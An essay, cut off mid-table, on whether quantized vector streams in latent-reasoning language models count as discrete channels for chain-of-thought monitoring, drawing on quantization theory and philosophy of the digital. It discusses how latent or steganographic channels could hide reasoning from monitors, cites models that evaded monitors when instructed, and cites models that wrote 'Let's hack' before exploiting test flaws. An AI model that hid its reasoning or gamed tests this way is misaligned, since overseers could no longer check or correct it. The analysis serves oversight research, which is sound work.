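# Whether a finely quantized vector stream counts as a discrete channel for oversight

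## Tokens, vectors and what an auditor needs from a channel

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually work through a hard problem by writing intermediate text before they answer. This text is called the *chain of thought*, and AI companies monitor it to check whether a model is about to do something unauthorised. It consists of *tokens*, which are items from the model's fixed vocabulary, mostly words and pieces of words. Researchers have also built models that replace some or all of this text with *vectors*, lists of thousands of numbers that no person can read directly. This is called latent reasoning, though many of its critics call it "neuralese". People explaining why text is easier to oversee often mention that tokens are discrete, meaning that each is a separate item from a finite list, while the numbers in a vector can vary smoothly.

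Suppose a regulator relied on that explanation and required AI models to pass information, from step to step and from model to model, only through discrete channels. A developer whose model passes vectors could round every number in them to the nearest value on a very long but finite list. Only finitely many vectors would be possible, so the stream would be discrete in the ordinary sense. But it could still carry nearly as much information as before, and it would be no easier to read. Would the developer have met the requirement?

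The rule is hypothetical, and the closest real proposal is milder. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to disclose whether their designs allow latent reasoning, or latent communication between copies of a model. The essay *What is neuralese?* calls for regulation "with teeth". Both appeared around the time of a dispute over OpenAI's model Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Understanding what is at stake in such a dispute requires knowing where information can and cannot go inside a language model.

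### How information gets from one step to the next

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes one *forward pass*, a run through the network from first layer to last. The model starts by looking up the newest token's vector, called its *embedding*, in a table. The embedding then goes through a stack of layers, probably around 100 in modern frontier models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. In each layer, an attention operation brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the result. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. That token joins the text, and the next pass starts with its embedding.

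Drawing a token discards a lot of information. Suppose the top vector gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, and the draw comes out "yes". The next pass begins with the embedding of "yes", just as it would if the probability of "yes" had been 99 per cent. According to *Reflections on Neuralese*, the draw loses almost all of the information in the last layer.

That information is not entirely lost, because the model stores activations from every past position in a cache, and later passes attend to them. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this route around the token is more limited than it first looks. The stored activations are "depth-frozen", meaning that a result computed at one layer is available afterwards only to the layers above it. If layer 60 of a 100-layer model works out something useful at one position, layers 61 to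 100 of every later pass can use it, but layers 1 to 60 cannot. However long the text goes on, the result gets at most 40 further layers of processing unless the model outputs it as a token and reads it back in at the bottom layer.

Later steps have broad access to earlier activations, but the token is still the only route from late layers back to early ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this. If a task needs a long enough chain of serial steps, the model must pass part of its reasoning through the chain of thought. The required length depends on the architecture, and researchers now measure it as *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that an auditor can understand.

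Computers in general don't require this restriction. Transformers, which include nearly all frontier models, have it because it lets developers train on all positions of a text at once. Each layer needs the layer below it but never the finished output of the previous position. When the model generates text, it produces tokens one after another anyway, and Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction then has no benefit, which makes it tempting to remove.

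The simplest way is to skip sampling a token. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", Hao and colleagues fed the vector from the model's top layer directly back in as the next input. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) contrasts an ordinary model, which goes from a question to a sequence of reasoning tokens to an answer, with a continuous-thought model, which replaces the reasoning tokens with a sequence of vectors and uses special markers to show where the latent stretch begins and ends. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that on one test of logical reasoning, Coconut and a version of GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning were both 98.8 per cent accurate, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. GPT-2 is small and old, so this is weak evidence of how the method would perform in frontier models.

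Wang and colleagues keep the token and send the vector along with it. Their model combines the sampled token's embedding $e_t$ with the previous top-layer vector $h_{t-1}$ as

$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector supplies the content of the next input, and the token only turns parts of it up or down. With one billion parameters and up to 400 billion tokens of training data, these models matched or came close to standard ones that had trained on roughly 1.5 times as much. They still print ordinary text. An auditor who looked only at that text would see nothing unusual, although most of what passes between steps would be somewhere else.

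The reported design of Astra, a looped transformer, differs from both. The data go through some of the layers several times before the model emits a token. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that this adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would, and does not by itself suppress the visible text. Information still returns to the first layer through the token. However, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. According to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, it is unclear whether the architecture is responsible. Looping also differs from the *vector stream* of the thought experiment, in which activation vectors pass from one step or model to the next in place of tokens.

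### Three properties that text has all at once

As a first definition, a channel is *discrete* if at each step it carries exactly one symbol from a finite set known in advance, its *alphabet*, and the receiver gets only the identity of that symbol. For ordinary text, the alphabet is the model's vocabulary.

*Bandwidth* is the maximum number of bits the channel can carry per step. For a discrete channel, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* gives 16.6 bits for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000, about as many as one of the thousands of numbers in a vector.

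*Conventional meaning* is the meaning a symbol has for a community of users, here human readers, independently of the model that sends it. "Password" meant something to English speakers before anyone trained a model on it. Models tend to pick up such meanings because they learn by predicting human text, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that using tokens roughly as people do makes those predictions accurate. Training doesn't guarantee this, however, and Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could come to use tokens with completely different meanings, which nobody could decode. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, distinguishes three forms of such encoded reasoning: gradual drift away from ordinary language, steganography (a hidden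 message inside innocent-looking text), and reasoning too alien for a reader to follow. In all three, the channel stays as discrete and narrow as it was, but people can no longer read the reasoning correctly.

Ordinary text has all three properties, while a raw vector stream, as people usually describe it, has none of them. Its numbers vary continuously, there are thousands of them per step, and no community uses them to mean anything. Comparing the two therefore changes three things at once. If auditors do better with text, we cannot tell from the comparison which property helped them, and collecting more observations of ordinary text will not resolve this.

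*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an explicit chain of thought as "a sequence of discrete tokens, which makes it inspectable", attributing inspectability to discreteness or to something that accompanies it. *Ulterior Motives* attributes the efficiency of continuous thought to the lack of a vocabulary bottleneck, which is a matter of bandwidth, and the safety concern to the lack of a human-readable trace, which is a matter of meaning. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* argues that converting the model's state to a token at each step removes minor noise, which would otherwise grow from step to step. Only the claim about noise is clearly about discreteness itself, and it concerns how well the model works more than how well anyone can oversee it.

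The *rounded stream* is the vector stream with every number rounded to one of very many levels. It is a useful comparison because it is discrete but differs little from the raw stream in bandwidth or conventional meaning. If an auditor can do a task with the rounded stream but not the raw one, discreteness made the task possible. If the auditor can do it with text but with neither stream, low bandwidth, conventional meaning or both must be responsible, and distinguishing between these explanations requires testing other channels. The auditor may also be able to do the task with the raw vectors.

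### What an auditor might want to do

An *auditor* is a person or trusted system that inspects a channel to learn what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists the model's actions, outputs, activations and chain of thought as material one could give to an automated monitor. "Easier to oversee" is vague unless we say what the auditor is trying to get from this material. Most of what an auditor wants from it is covered by seven tasks.

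1. Keep a complete record: save everything that went through the channel, so that nothing the receiver got is missing. The printed text of Wang and colleagues' model fails here, because a vector travelled with each token.
2. Replay a run: feed the record back in and obtain the same computation again. With a standard transformer the text is enough in principle, in spite of the stored activations, since anyone who has the model's weights can recompute those from the tokens.
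3. Search and count: find every place where a given symbol occurs, and compare how often it occurs in different runs.
4. Intervene on a symbol: change one item and see what changes downstream. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought and checking whether the final answer moves. If it seldom does, the text may be mostly for show.
5. Cap the information passed: guarantee that no more than a certain number of bits got through, whatever they were about.
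6. Read the content: understand the model's reasoning from what the channel carries.
7. Detect misbehaviour: tell whether the model is doing some particular thing that it should not do.

An auditor can record, replay, search, intervene on and cap a channel without understanding its symbols, and some of these operations may not require symbols at all. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) intervenes on the vectors of a latent-reasoning model to test whether manipulating them changes the output predictably, without first rounding them to a set of symbols.

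Reading is more demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that if people understand what is at some point in a computation, they should be able to answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking there. In practice, other language models usually take this test in place of people because they are faster. This weakens the test a little, since a channel could be clear to another model but obscure to humans.

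Detection requires less from the channel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a set of intermediate values monitorable for a condition if an auditor who has those values and the prompt can evaluate whether the condition holds of the final response. The auditor doesn't need to understand anything else in the channel. Schulz's proposed safety argument similarly requires that the model be unable to reason about a specified dangerous capability without the monitor catching it. Irrelevant or unfaithful text elsewhere doesn't weaken the argument. Detection can be very easy with ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before they exploited a flaw in a test. Detection of that kind depends on reading the text.

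Reasoning can be unreadable and still be monitorable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compares written chains of thought with latent ones on mathematical reasoning and question answering, and finds that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable. The result depends on the task and on the monitor. The tasks do not involve a capable model trying to hide something, so the finding does not carry over to the cases that worry people most.

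## Rounding a vector stream and what the rounding changes

Which of these tasks the rounded stream supports depends on its dimensions. The example here is a model that passes itself a vector of 4,096 coordinates at every step. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of ways for models to exchange vectors, treats 4,096 as the low end of the typical width. In the raw stream, each coordinate reaches the next step exactly as the network computed it. To round the stream, the developer adds a *quantizer* that replaces each coordinate with the nearest of 256 levels before the next step.

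### Building the stream

*Quantization* (Gray and Neuhoff, 1998) defines a quantizer as a rule that divides the number line into intervals, or cells, and replaces every value in a cell with a single level assigned to that cell. The quantizer is *uniform* if the levels are equally spaced and the cell boundaries lie midway between them. The spacing between levels is the *step size*, Δ.

Suppose the coordinates nearly always lie between −8 and 8, and the developer cuts that range into 256 cells. Each cell then has width Δ = 16/256 = 0.0625. A coordinate of 1.37 falls in cell 149, counting from zero, and that cell's level is 1.34375. The quantizer sends the number 149, and the next step computes with 1.34375 instead of 1.37. A coordinate outside the range gets the outermost level however far out it lies, so its error has no upper limit.

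Specifying one of 256 levels takes 8 bits, so the whole vector takes 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits. The alphabet has 256 to the power 4,096 members, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. The alphabet is still finite and known in advance, so the stream is discrete by the first definition. At 16.6 bits per token, one step of the rounded stream can carry as much information as about 1,970 tokens.

Coarser rounding narrows the channel less than one might expect. With $d$ coordinates and $L$ levels each, the bandwidth is

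$$B = d \log_2 L.$$

The number of bits per step is the number of coordinates times the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels, so reducing the levels lowers the total only slowly. If the developer keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so that $L = 2$, the stream still carries 4,096 bits per step, as much as 247 tokens. To get down to the bandwidth of one token at two levels, the developer would have to discard all but 17 coordinates, though a codebook with few enough entries would also work. A rule limiting how finely developers may divide each number would therefore do little to limit how much information gets through.

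A cleaner comparison with text is a channel where the model passes one number per step, rounded to one of 100,000 levels. This channel has the alphabet size and bandwidth of a token, but no community of readers uses its levels to mean anything. If an auditor can do a task with text but not with this channel, neither discreteness nor low bandwidth can explain the difference. The match is imperfect because the levels are ordered. A receiver will probably treat levels 48,213 and 48,214 almost alike, while neighbouring entries in a token vocabulary may be unrelated.

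| Channel | Possible symbols per step | Bits per step | Conventional meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^5 | 16.6 | yes |
| One number, 100,000 levels | 10^5 | 16.6 | no |
| 4,096 numbers, 2 levels each | about 10^1,233 | 4,096 | no |
| 4,096 numbers, 256 levels each | about 10^9,864 | 32,768 | no |

### What the rounding loses

Rounding to the nearest level can move a coordinate by at most Δ/2 in either direction, provided it was in range. If all errors in that interval are equally likely, the average squared error is

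$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

For Δ = 0.0625, the mean squared error is about 0.0003, which means a typical error of 0.018 on coordinates whose typical size might be 1. Each extra bit per coordinate halves Δ, which divides the squared error by four. Gray (2015), in *A Partial Hstry of Losy Compression* (spelling as in the original), traces the formula to work on telephone signals in 1948, and essentially the same result to 1898. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (2026) gives the same factor of four per bit for the best achievable error when multiplying rounded matrices. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's computing time.

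A small error in the numbers does not by itself show that little information has gone missing. For that we need *entropy*, the average number of bits it takes to specify the value of a variable. A continuous variable $X$ would need infinitely many, but it has a related quantity called differential entropy, $h(X)$, which measures how spread out its values are. TU Berlin's *Connections Between Discrete and Continuous Entropy* gives the theorem that links the two. If $X_\Delta$ is $X$ rounded with step size Δ, then for small Δ

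$$H(X_\Delta) \approx h(X) - \log_2 \Delta.$$

Halving the step size adds one bit to the entropy of a rounded value. In an example from MIT's *Lecture 15*, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of zero, and sorting it into eight bins gives 3 bits. If a coordinate of the rounded stream follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, $h(X)$ is about 2.05 bits, and a step size of 0.0625 adds $-\log_2 0.0625 = 4$ bits. The coordinate therefore carries about 6 bits on average. Its 256 levels could carry 8, but values near the ends of the range hardly ever occur.

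As Δ shrinks, this entropy grows without limit, which makes it look as if a raw vector must convey far more than any rounded one. But the additional bits are just further decimal places of the same numbers. How much they convey depends on whether anything at the other end varies with them. *Mutual information*, $I(X;Y)$, measures this as the number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another. Let $X$ be something the sender computed and $Y$ something the receiver goes on to compute. After rounding both,

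$$I(X_\Delta;Y_\Delta) = H(X_\Delta) - H(X_\Delta \mid Y_\Delta) \approx \big(h(X) - \log_2 \Delta\big) - \big(h(X \mid Y) - \log_2 \Delta\big) = I(X;Y).$$

As the rounding gets finer, each variable's entropy grows without bound, but the information the variables share approaches its value for the unrounded variables because the two terms in log Δ cancel.

Fine rounding of a vector stream leaves what one step communicates to the next almost unchanged. The reason is the same as for two thermometers in one room. Both readings can be written to more decimal places, but after the second or third place the digits on one thermometer no longer help to predict the digits on the other, so dropping them removes no information that the two readings share. A model that could plan a deception in the raw stream could therefore very probably plan it in the rounded one.

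Sometimes even coarse rounding is enough. In *Information-Distilling Quantizers*, Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues proved that when a yes-or-no variable is only weakly related to a measurement, a suitable quantizer can always keep a constant fraction of the information $I$ that the measurement carries about the variable, using a number of levels that grows only as the logarithm of $1/I$. This result applies to quantizers designed for the purpose, whereas the uniform quantizer above is chosen without regard to what the receiver needs.

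The cancellation assumes that $Y$ depends on $X$ somewhat imprecisely. If the receiver could use every decimal place of a real number, the mutual information would be infinite, and any rounding would make it finite. Some exact tasks also have a sharp precision threshold. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) considers a one-layer transformer whose single attention head outputs one number. The transformer must decide whether two strings of $m$ bits are identical. With a particular arrangement of the input, $m/2$ bits of precision are necessary and sufficient, so for 32-bit strings the task is possible at 16 bits of precision but not at 15. A stream of 4,096 coordinates has far more room to spread out such a comparison, but "almost unchanged" describes an average and does not guarantee that every computation survives rounding.

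### Levels that exist and levels the receiver can use

According to Gray and Neuhoff, early telephone engineers found that rounding a signal to one of typically 64 levels before transmission made it more resistant to noise, because the receiver only had to decide which level the sender had meant. Using fewer levels made that decision easier but increased the rounding error, while adding levels would eventually put neighbouring ones so close together that noise made them indistinguishable.

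Suppose each coordinate of a vector stream picks up random noise on its way to the receiver, and the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. If both follow bell curves, the information that gets through is the differential entropy of what arrives minus that of the noise alone, which works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 100) \approx 3.3 \text{ bits per coordinate}.$$

At this noise level, each coordinate carries at most about 3.3 bits, the capacity of ten perfectly distinguishable levels, whether the quantizer has 256 levels or 65,536. Across 4,096 coordinates with independent noise, the limit is roughly 13,600 bits per step. That is well under half of the nominal 32,768 bits for a 256-level quantizer, but still about 820 times the capacity of a token.

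Inside a digital computer there is normally no such noise, and a level sent as 149 arrives as 149. Levels can go to waste for other reasons, however. A transformer's activations often include a few enormous values, and these can ruin a uniform quantizer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseQuant*, write the step size for $b$ bits as

$$s_b = \frac{\max(x) - \min(x)}{2^b - 1},$$

so the largest and smallest coordinates fix the spacing for all the others. If one coordinate is 300 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, then at 8 bits the step size is about 1.18. The other 4,095 coordinates can only come out as −1.18, 0 or 1.18, and 253 of the 256 levels go unused by nearly the whole vector. At 4 bits the step size is 20, and everything but the large coordinate becomes zero.

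The example is realistic. In a model with 27 billion parameters, *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) measured peak activations between 48 and 368 times the root-mean-square value, depending on the part of the network. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) attributes such peaks to residual connections, the paths by which each layer adds its output to a running total. Transformers without these connections kept activations close to a bell curve and tolerated coarse rounding much better, though they did slightly worse at full precision. Engineers usually keep the architecture and either rotate the vector before rounding, which spreads a large value over many coordinates and can be undone afterwards, or give each small block of coordinates its own scale. A developer of the rounded stream would need something similar, since the fixed range from −8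 to 8 would cut a coordinate of 300 down to 8.

The receiver can also limit how much information gets through. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model can extract from one input vector. They froze the model and adjusted the vector, using the kind of optimization that trains a network, until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the vector has 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits, so its nominal capacity is 32,768 bits, which happens to match that of the rounded stream. The model extracted about 2,120 bits on passages from books and 2,265 on random words, or about 7 per cent of the nominal capacity. Llama-3.1-8B extracted about 4,870 bits, and could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly because it could predict much of the wording without the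 vector.

These numbers probably overstate what a model puts into a vector in ordinary use, because Kuratov and colleagues optimized a fresh vector for every text. They note that methods in which a network writes the vector in a single pass seldom compress text more than tenfold without loss. The numbers may also understate what a model could learn to extract, since neither Llama model was trained to read such vectors. Even so, 2,120 bits is about 128 times the capacity of a token. The number of levels sets only an upper limit on how much a stream conveys, so an auditor cannot determine the actual amount from it.

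### How coarsely real systems already round

Language models usually run in a 16-bit number format, which has 65,536 bit patterns. Each coordinate of a "continuous" vector therefore already takes one of at most 65,536 values, and a vector of 4,096 coordinates occupies 65,536 bits. Rounding each coordinate to 256 levels, which need 8 bits, only halves the bandwidth. By the first definition, a developer could argue that a vector stream is discrete even before this rounding, unless the regulator adopted one of the stricter definitions of "digital" that philosophers have proposed.

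Commercial hardware can round numbers to far fewer than 256 levels. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each number 4 bits, enough for 16 patterns. To handle large values, every block of 16 numbers shares a scale and the whole array shares another, as *QATFactory* (2026) describes. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* counts the format as 4.5 bits per number because the block scales also take up space. At that rate, a vector of 4,096 coordinates still has room for about 1,110 tokens.

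*K2-Horizon* (2026) measures how such rounding affects performance in a model with 375 billion parameters, holding the weights at 4 bits and varying only the activations. The average over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit activations (256 levels). It rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations, a gain about as large as the loss at 4 bits, so differences of this size may be little more than chance. *ARCQuant* (2026) likewise reports that a 32-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations performed almost the same as its 16-bit version.

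Rounding lowers the scores of smaller models more, and the choice of method matters a good deal. Zhao and colleagues rounded weights, activations and the attention cache together to 4 bits. With the best existing method, Llama-3-8B's average score on six question-answering tests dropped from 73.2 to 71.2, while the 70-billion-parameter version's dropped only from 80.0 to 79.0. Returning the activations in four of the smaller model's 32 layers to 8 bits raised its score to 72.3. The enormous values appear and disappear in these four layers, the first three and the last.

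These losses are small even though the rounding errors are fairly large. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* found that rounding activations to NVFP4 introduced a relative error of 7.5 to 9.2 per cent. If this is a ratio of root-mean-square sizes, the signal was about 120 to 180 times as powerful as the error, not far from the ratio of 100 in the noise example. Large networks evidently make little use of the fine detail in their activations.

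The attention cache, where a model keeps activations from earlier positions, tolerates about as much rounding. *Kitty* (2025) found almost no loss in two 8-billion-parameter models when the cache went from 16 bits per number to 4. At 2 bits, with the same method, average accuracy fell by 15.2 points in one model and 10.2 in the other. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports problems at 2 bits and finds 4-bit execution much more stable. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) tested a 4-bit cache meant for imperfect memory chips, and accuracy held steady with physical noise of up to 3 per cent of the full range. If the 16 levels were evenly spaced, noise of that size would be nearly half the gap between adjacent levels.

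A model can still work with fewer than two bits per number, however. *LoopVQ* (2026) replaced each group of 16 cached numbers with one of 256 stored patterns, or half a bit per number. The model it tested, Ouro-1.4B, is a looped transformer, as Astra reportedly is. With this compression, Ouro averaged 50.8 on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, against 56.4 with a 16-bit cache. Combining the technique with an older one raised the average to 54.9, whereas the older methods alone scored below 20. The collapse that *Kitty* observed therefore depends partly on rounding each number separately.

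All of these models still print tokens, which limits how far the results apply to a vector stream. There, the rounded output of one step is the input of the next, so an error can change the following vector, which the quantizer then rounds too. Gray warns that the standard theory of rounding error breaks down in feedback loops like this, and that no rigorous result justifies treating the error there as random noise. The formula Δ²/12 therefore describes the error in one step but can't be used to predict how it develops over a thousand. The 27-billion-parameter model is somewhat reassuring, because many of its layers carry a running state from one position to the next and it still worked with 4-bit inputs to those layers.

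A developer could also train the model with the quantizer in place, so that it learns to encode important information in a way that survives rounding. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives ordinary training nothing to follow, so *QATFactory* uses the standard method of treating rounding as if it left values unchanged when computing updates. Rounding activations during training with MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 57.8 to 66.0 per cent, but doing so with NVFP4 brought no improvement. The rounded stream has 256 levels per coordinate, 16 times as many as either format.

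## What definitions of discreteness say about the rounded stream

The plain definition used so far requires only a finite alphabet, so even a raw vector stream in a 16-bit format is discrete. A regulator who wanted to exclude vector streams would therefore need a stricter definition. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several definitions, mostly of the related word "digital", and Katz (2016) observes that there is no agreement on which is best. This is partly because the definitions were meant to explain different things.

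Three cases show where the definitions differ. The first is a printed letter. The second is a stepped dial that clicks through 1,000 positions, each adding one ohm of resistance to a circuit. The third is the rounded stream, which has 4,096 coordinates at 256 levels each. For each, it helps to ask whether a person or a machine can reliably identify the symbol, and whether a neighbouring symbol would have affected the receiver noticeably differently.

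### Symbols that one can tell apart

The plain definition of a discrete channel comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which describes it as a system that can transmit a sequence of choices from a finite set of elementary symbols. Shannon wanted to measure how much a channel can carry, which depends only on how many different messages it could have sent. A teletype with 32 symbols carries five bits per symbol whatever the symbols stand for, and Shannon called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The letter, the dial and the rounded stream are all discrete on this definition. Shannon counted rounded signals as discrete sources, listing quantized speech and television signals alongside written English, German and Chinese.

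His definition leaves open what counts as one symbol. If a symbol is the whole vector, the rounded stream has an alphabet of 256^4,096 symbols and sends one per step. If a symbol is a single coordinate, the alphabet has only 256 symbols, far fewer than a token vocabulary, and the stream sends 4,096 of them per step. The capacity is the same either way, so a rule that limited only the size of the alphabet would not limit how much information the stream can carry.

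The definition also does not depend on any order among the symbols, or on whether levels 149 and 150 have similar effects. If a developer numbered the 256 levels at random and gave the receiver a table to undo the scrambling, Shannon's measure of capacity, which counts the permitted sequences, would stay the same.

Nelson Goodman required more of a set of symbols in *Languages of Art* (1968). He wanted to explain why every accurate copy of a musical score is a genuine instance of it, while even the most exact copy of a painting is a forgery. Part of his answer was that music has a notation. Each character in a notation, such as the letter *a*, is a class of marks, and it must be possible to tell which class a mark belongs to. Goodman called this condition finite differentiation. For any two characters and any mark that does not belong to both, it must be theoretically possible to determine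 that the mark does not belong to the one or that it does not belong to the other (quoted in Guczalski 2022, *The Density of Symbol Systems*).

Goodman's example of a scheme that fails differentiation is a set of straight lines in which even the smallest difference in length makes a different character. No ruler is precise enough to determine which character a given line belongs to. Such a scheme is *syntactically dense*, meaning that its characters are ordered so that there is always a third between any two. Goodman called dense schemes analog and required digital schemes to be differentiated throughout.

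The letter and the dial are differentiated. The rounded stream cannot be dense, because density requires infinitely many characters, but it is differentiated only after the quantizer. Before the quantizer, a coordinate of 1.3749 belongs to cell 149 and one of 1.3751 to cell 150, and a measurement of limited precision cannot determine which cell a value belongs to if it lies close enough to the boundary at 1.375. Afterward, the computer holds the number 149 as eight bits, and each bit is a voltage. *Defining Digitalities I* (Haigh, 2023) explains that a manufacturer might guarantee that a chip treats anything from 2 to 5 volts as high and anything from 0 to 0.8 volts as low. The gap between 0.8 and 2 volts keeps the two apart. The rounded stream is therefore differentiated because of how computers store bits. The same is true of the raw stream in its 16-bit format, so Goodman's definition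 does not help the regulator.

It also fits vectors less well than lengths. Density depends on an order, and in 1976 Goodman added that a character lying between two others must be harder to tell from each of them than they are from each other. Guczalski shows that if the order must place a character between two others whenever this condition holds, even four characters can make ordering impossible. His example is four grey rectangles in two sizes and two shades. Each rectangle differs from one neighbour in size and from another in shade, so it should lie between them, but applying this rule to all four leads to a contradiction. Four vectors with two coordinates, each at one of two levels, have the same structure. Whole vectors do not lie along a line, so "smooth" and "stepwise" describe a single coordinate better than a whole vector.

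### The stepped dial

The dial comes from David Lewis's reply to Goodman, *Analog and Digital* (1971). Electrical analog computers sometimes took their inputs as settings of variable resistors, so that 137 ohms stood for the number 137. The resistor might have a contact that slides along a wire, or a switch with a very large but finite number of positions. Lewis did not know which kind engineers used, but he thought the computer would be analog in either case. On Goodman's definition, the switch would make the representation digital.

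Lewis proposed instead that analog representation uses a physical magnitude that is basic in physics, such as resistance, or one that is simply related to a basic magnitude. He counted rounded magnitudes as simply related, so the dial is analog. Digital representation uses the many combinations of several magnitudes, each of which can take only a few values. In one of his examples, a computer has 36 pairs of wires, and the voltage across each pair counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Together the pairs can represent about 69 billion numbers. A car's odometer works the same way, with wheels that have ten positions each.

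For the rounded stream, the verdict depends on the hardware. Suppose a chip held each coordinate as one of 256 voltages on its own wire. That would amount to 4,096 stepped dials side by side, and on Lewis's definition each of them would be analog. An ordinary computer holds each coordinate as eight bits, which makes the representation digital. The next step of the model receives the same numbers in both cases, and an auditor who recorded them would have the same record. Lewis's definition is stricter than Goodman's, but what it adds has no bearing on oversight. (It also covers only the representation of numbers, so it does not apply to a printed letter unless we treat the letter as a numeral.)

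Corey Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, argued that defining analog as smooth variation and digital as stepwise variation cannot account for how cognitive scientists use representations. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, added historical examples of analog computers that were discrete. On his account, a representation is analog if some property of it grows and shrinks along with the quantity it represents. The dial is analog because it has more resistance when set to 200 than when set to 100, and it is also discrete because it moves in steps. A printed 9 is not analog, because no property of the digit grows with the number it represents. Haigh similarly contrasts bar charts, where a longer bar means a larger quantity, with digits, which keep the same value when enlarged.

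The rounded stream is discrete on Maley's account and may be analog as well. If one coordinate rose by a level with each small increase in the model's confidence that a claim was false, it would represent that confidence as the dial represents a number. But applying the test requires knowing what the coordinate represents, which an auditor looking at an unreadable stream does not know.

It is easier to find out whether neighbouring levels have similar effects. Neighbouring letters often don't. Changing the *b* in "bat" to the next letter of the alphabet gives "cat", and alphabetical order doesn't predict how the meaning changes. In the rounded stream, moving one level up changes a coordinate by 0.0625, and large models seem to work without distinctions that fine when they run with 4-bit activations. Unless a model trained to communicate through vectors came to rely on such small differences,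 neighbouring levels would have similar effects on its next step, as neighbouring settings of a dial do, even though the computer stores the stream in the same way as text.

### Reading depends on the reader

John Haugeland's "Analog and Analog" (1981) defines a device as digital if its procedures for writing and reading symbols are *positive* and *reliable*. A positive procedure can succeed completely, not just within a margin of error. A reliable one nearly always does succeed under stated operating conditions. Together, these properties make exact copying possible. A typist can copy a copy of a copy and end up with the same letters, whereas small errors build up when a carpenter cuts each plank to the length of the one before.

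A printed letter meets Haugeland's definition for both people and machines. The dial does too if its clicks are firm, because an attempt to set it to position 137 either succeeds or fails. Haugeland's definition therefore conflicts with Lewis's on the dial. People and machines also begin to differ here, since a person turning an unmarked knob with 1,000 positions would have to count the clicks and would probably lose count, while a machine could count them easily.

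The difference is much larger for the rounded stream. An ordinary computer can copy the level numbers indefinitely without error. A person could copy them from a printout, but at one number per second a single step would take 68 minutes. How reliably a machine can copy them also depends on the hardware. If a chip held 256 levels within a 5-volt range, neighbouring levels would be about 20 millivolts apart, compared with 1.2 volts in Haigh's example. Haigh notes that even ten levels, one for each decimal digit, would need far more complex circuits and produce more misreadings.

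"Reading" in Haugeland's sense means identifying a symbol. A typist who knows no Greek can read Greek letters this way and copy a page of Plato perfectly. This kind of reading is enough for an auditor who only wants to keep a record or replay a run.

For Haigh, something is digital when a person or machine reads it as one of a finite set of symbols, and nothing is digital or analog in itself. The liquid in a thermometer expands smoothly, but someone who writes down 39.5 degrees has read it digitally. *On representing information* (Frigerio, Giordani and Mari, 2013) likewise bases the distinction on how people define a code, not on the physical material that carries it.

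If discreteness depends on the reader, there is no single answer to whether the rounded stream is discrete, because it has several readers. An auditing program compares level numbers and treats 149 and 150 as being as different as 149 and 12. The model's next step probably treats 149 and 150 almost alike. With ordinary text, the program, the model and a human reader all distinguish "yes" from "no". But even with text, these readers don't always make the same distinctions, since many vocabularies have separate tokens for one space and for two, and a person could easily miss that difference on a page.

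### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Printed letter | Stepped dial | Rounded stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon: choices from a finite set | discrete | discrete | discrete |
| Goodman: finitely differentiated characters | digital | digital | digital once stored as bits |
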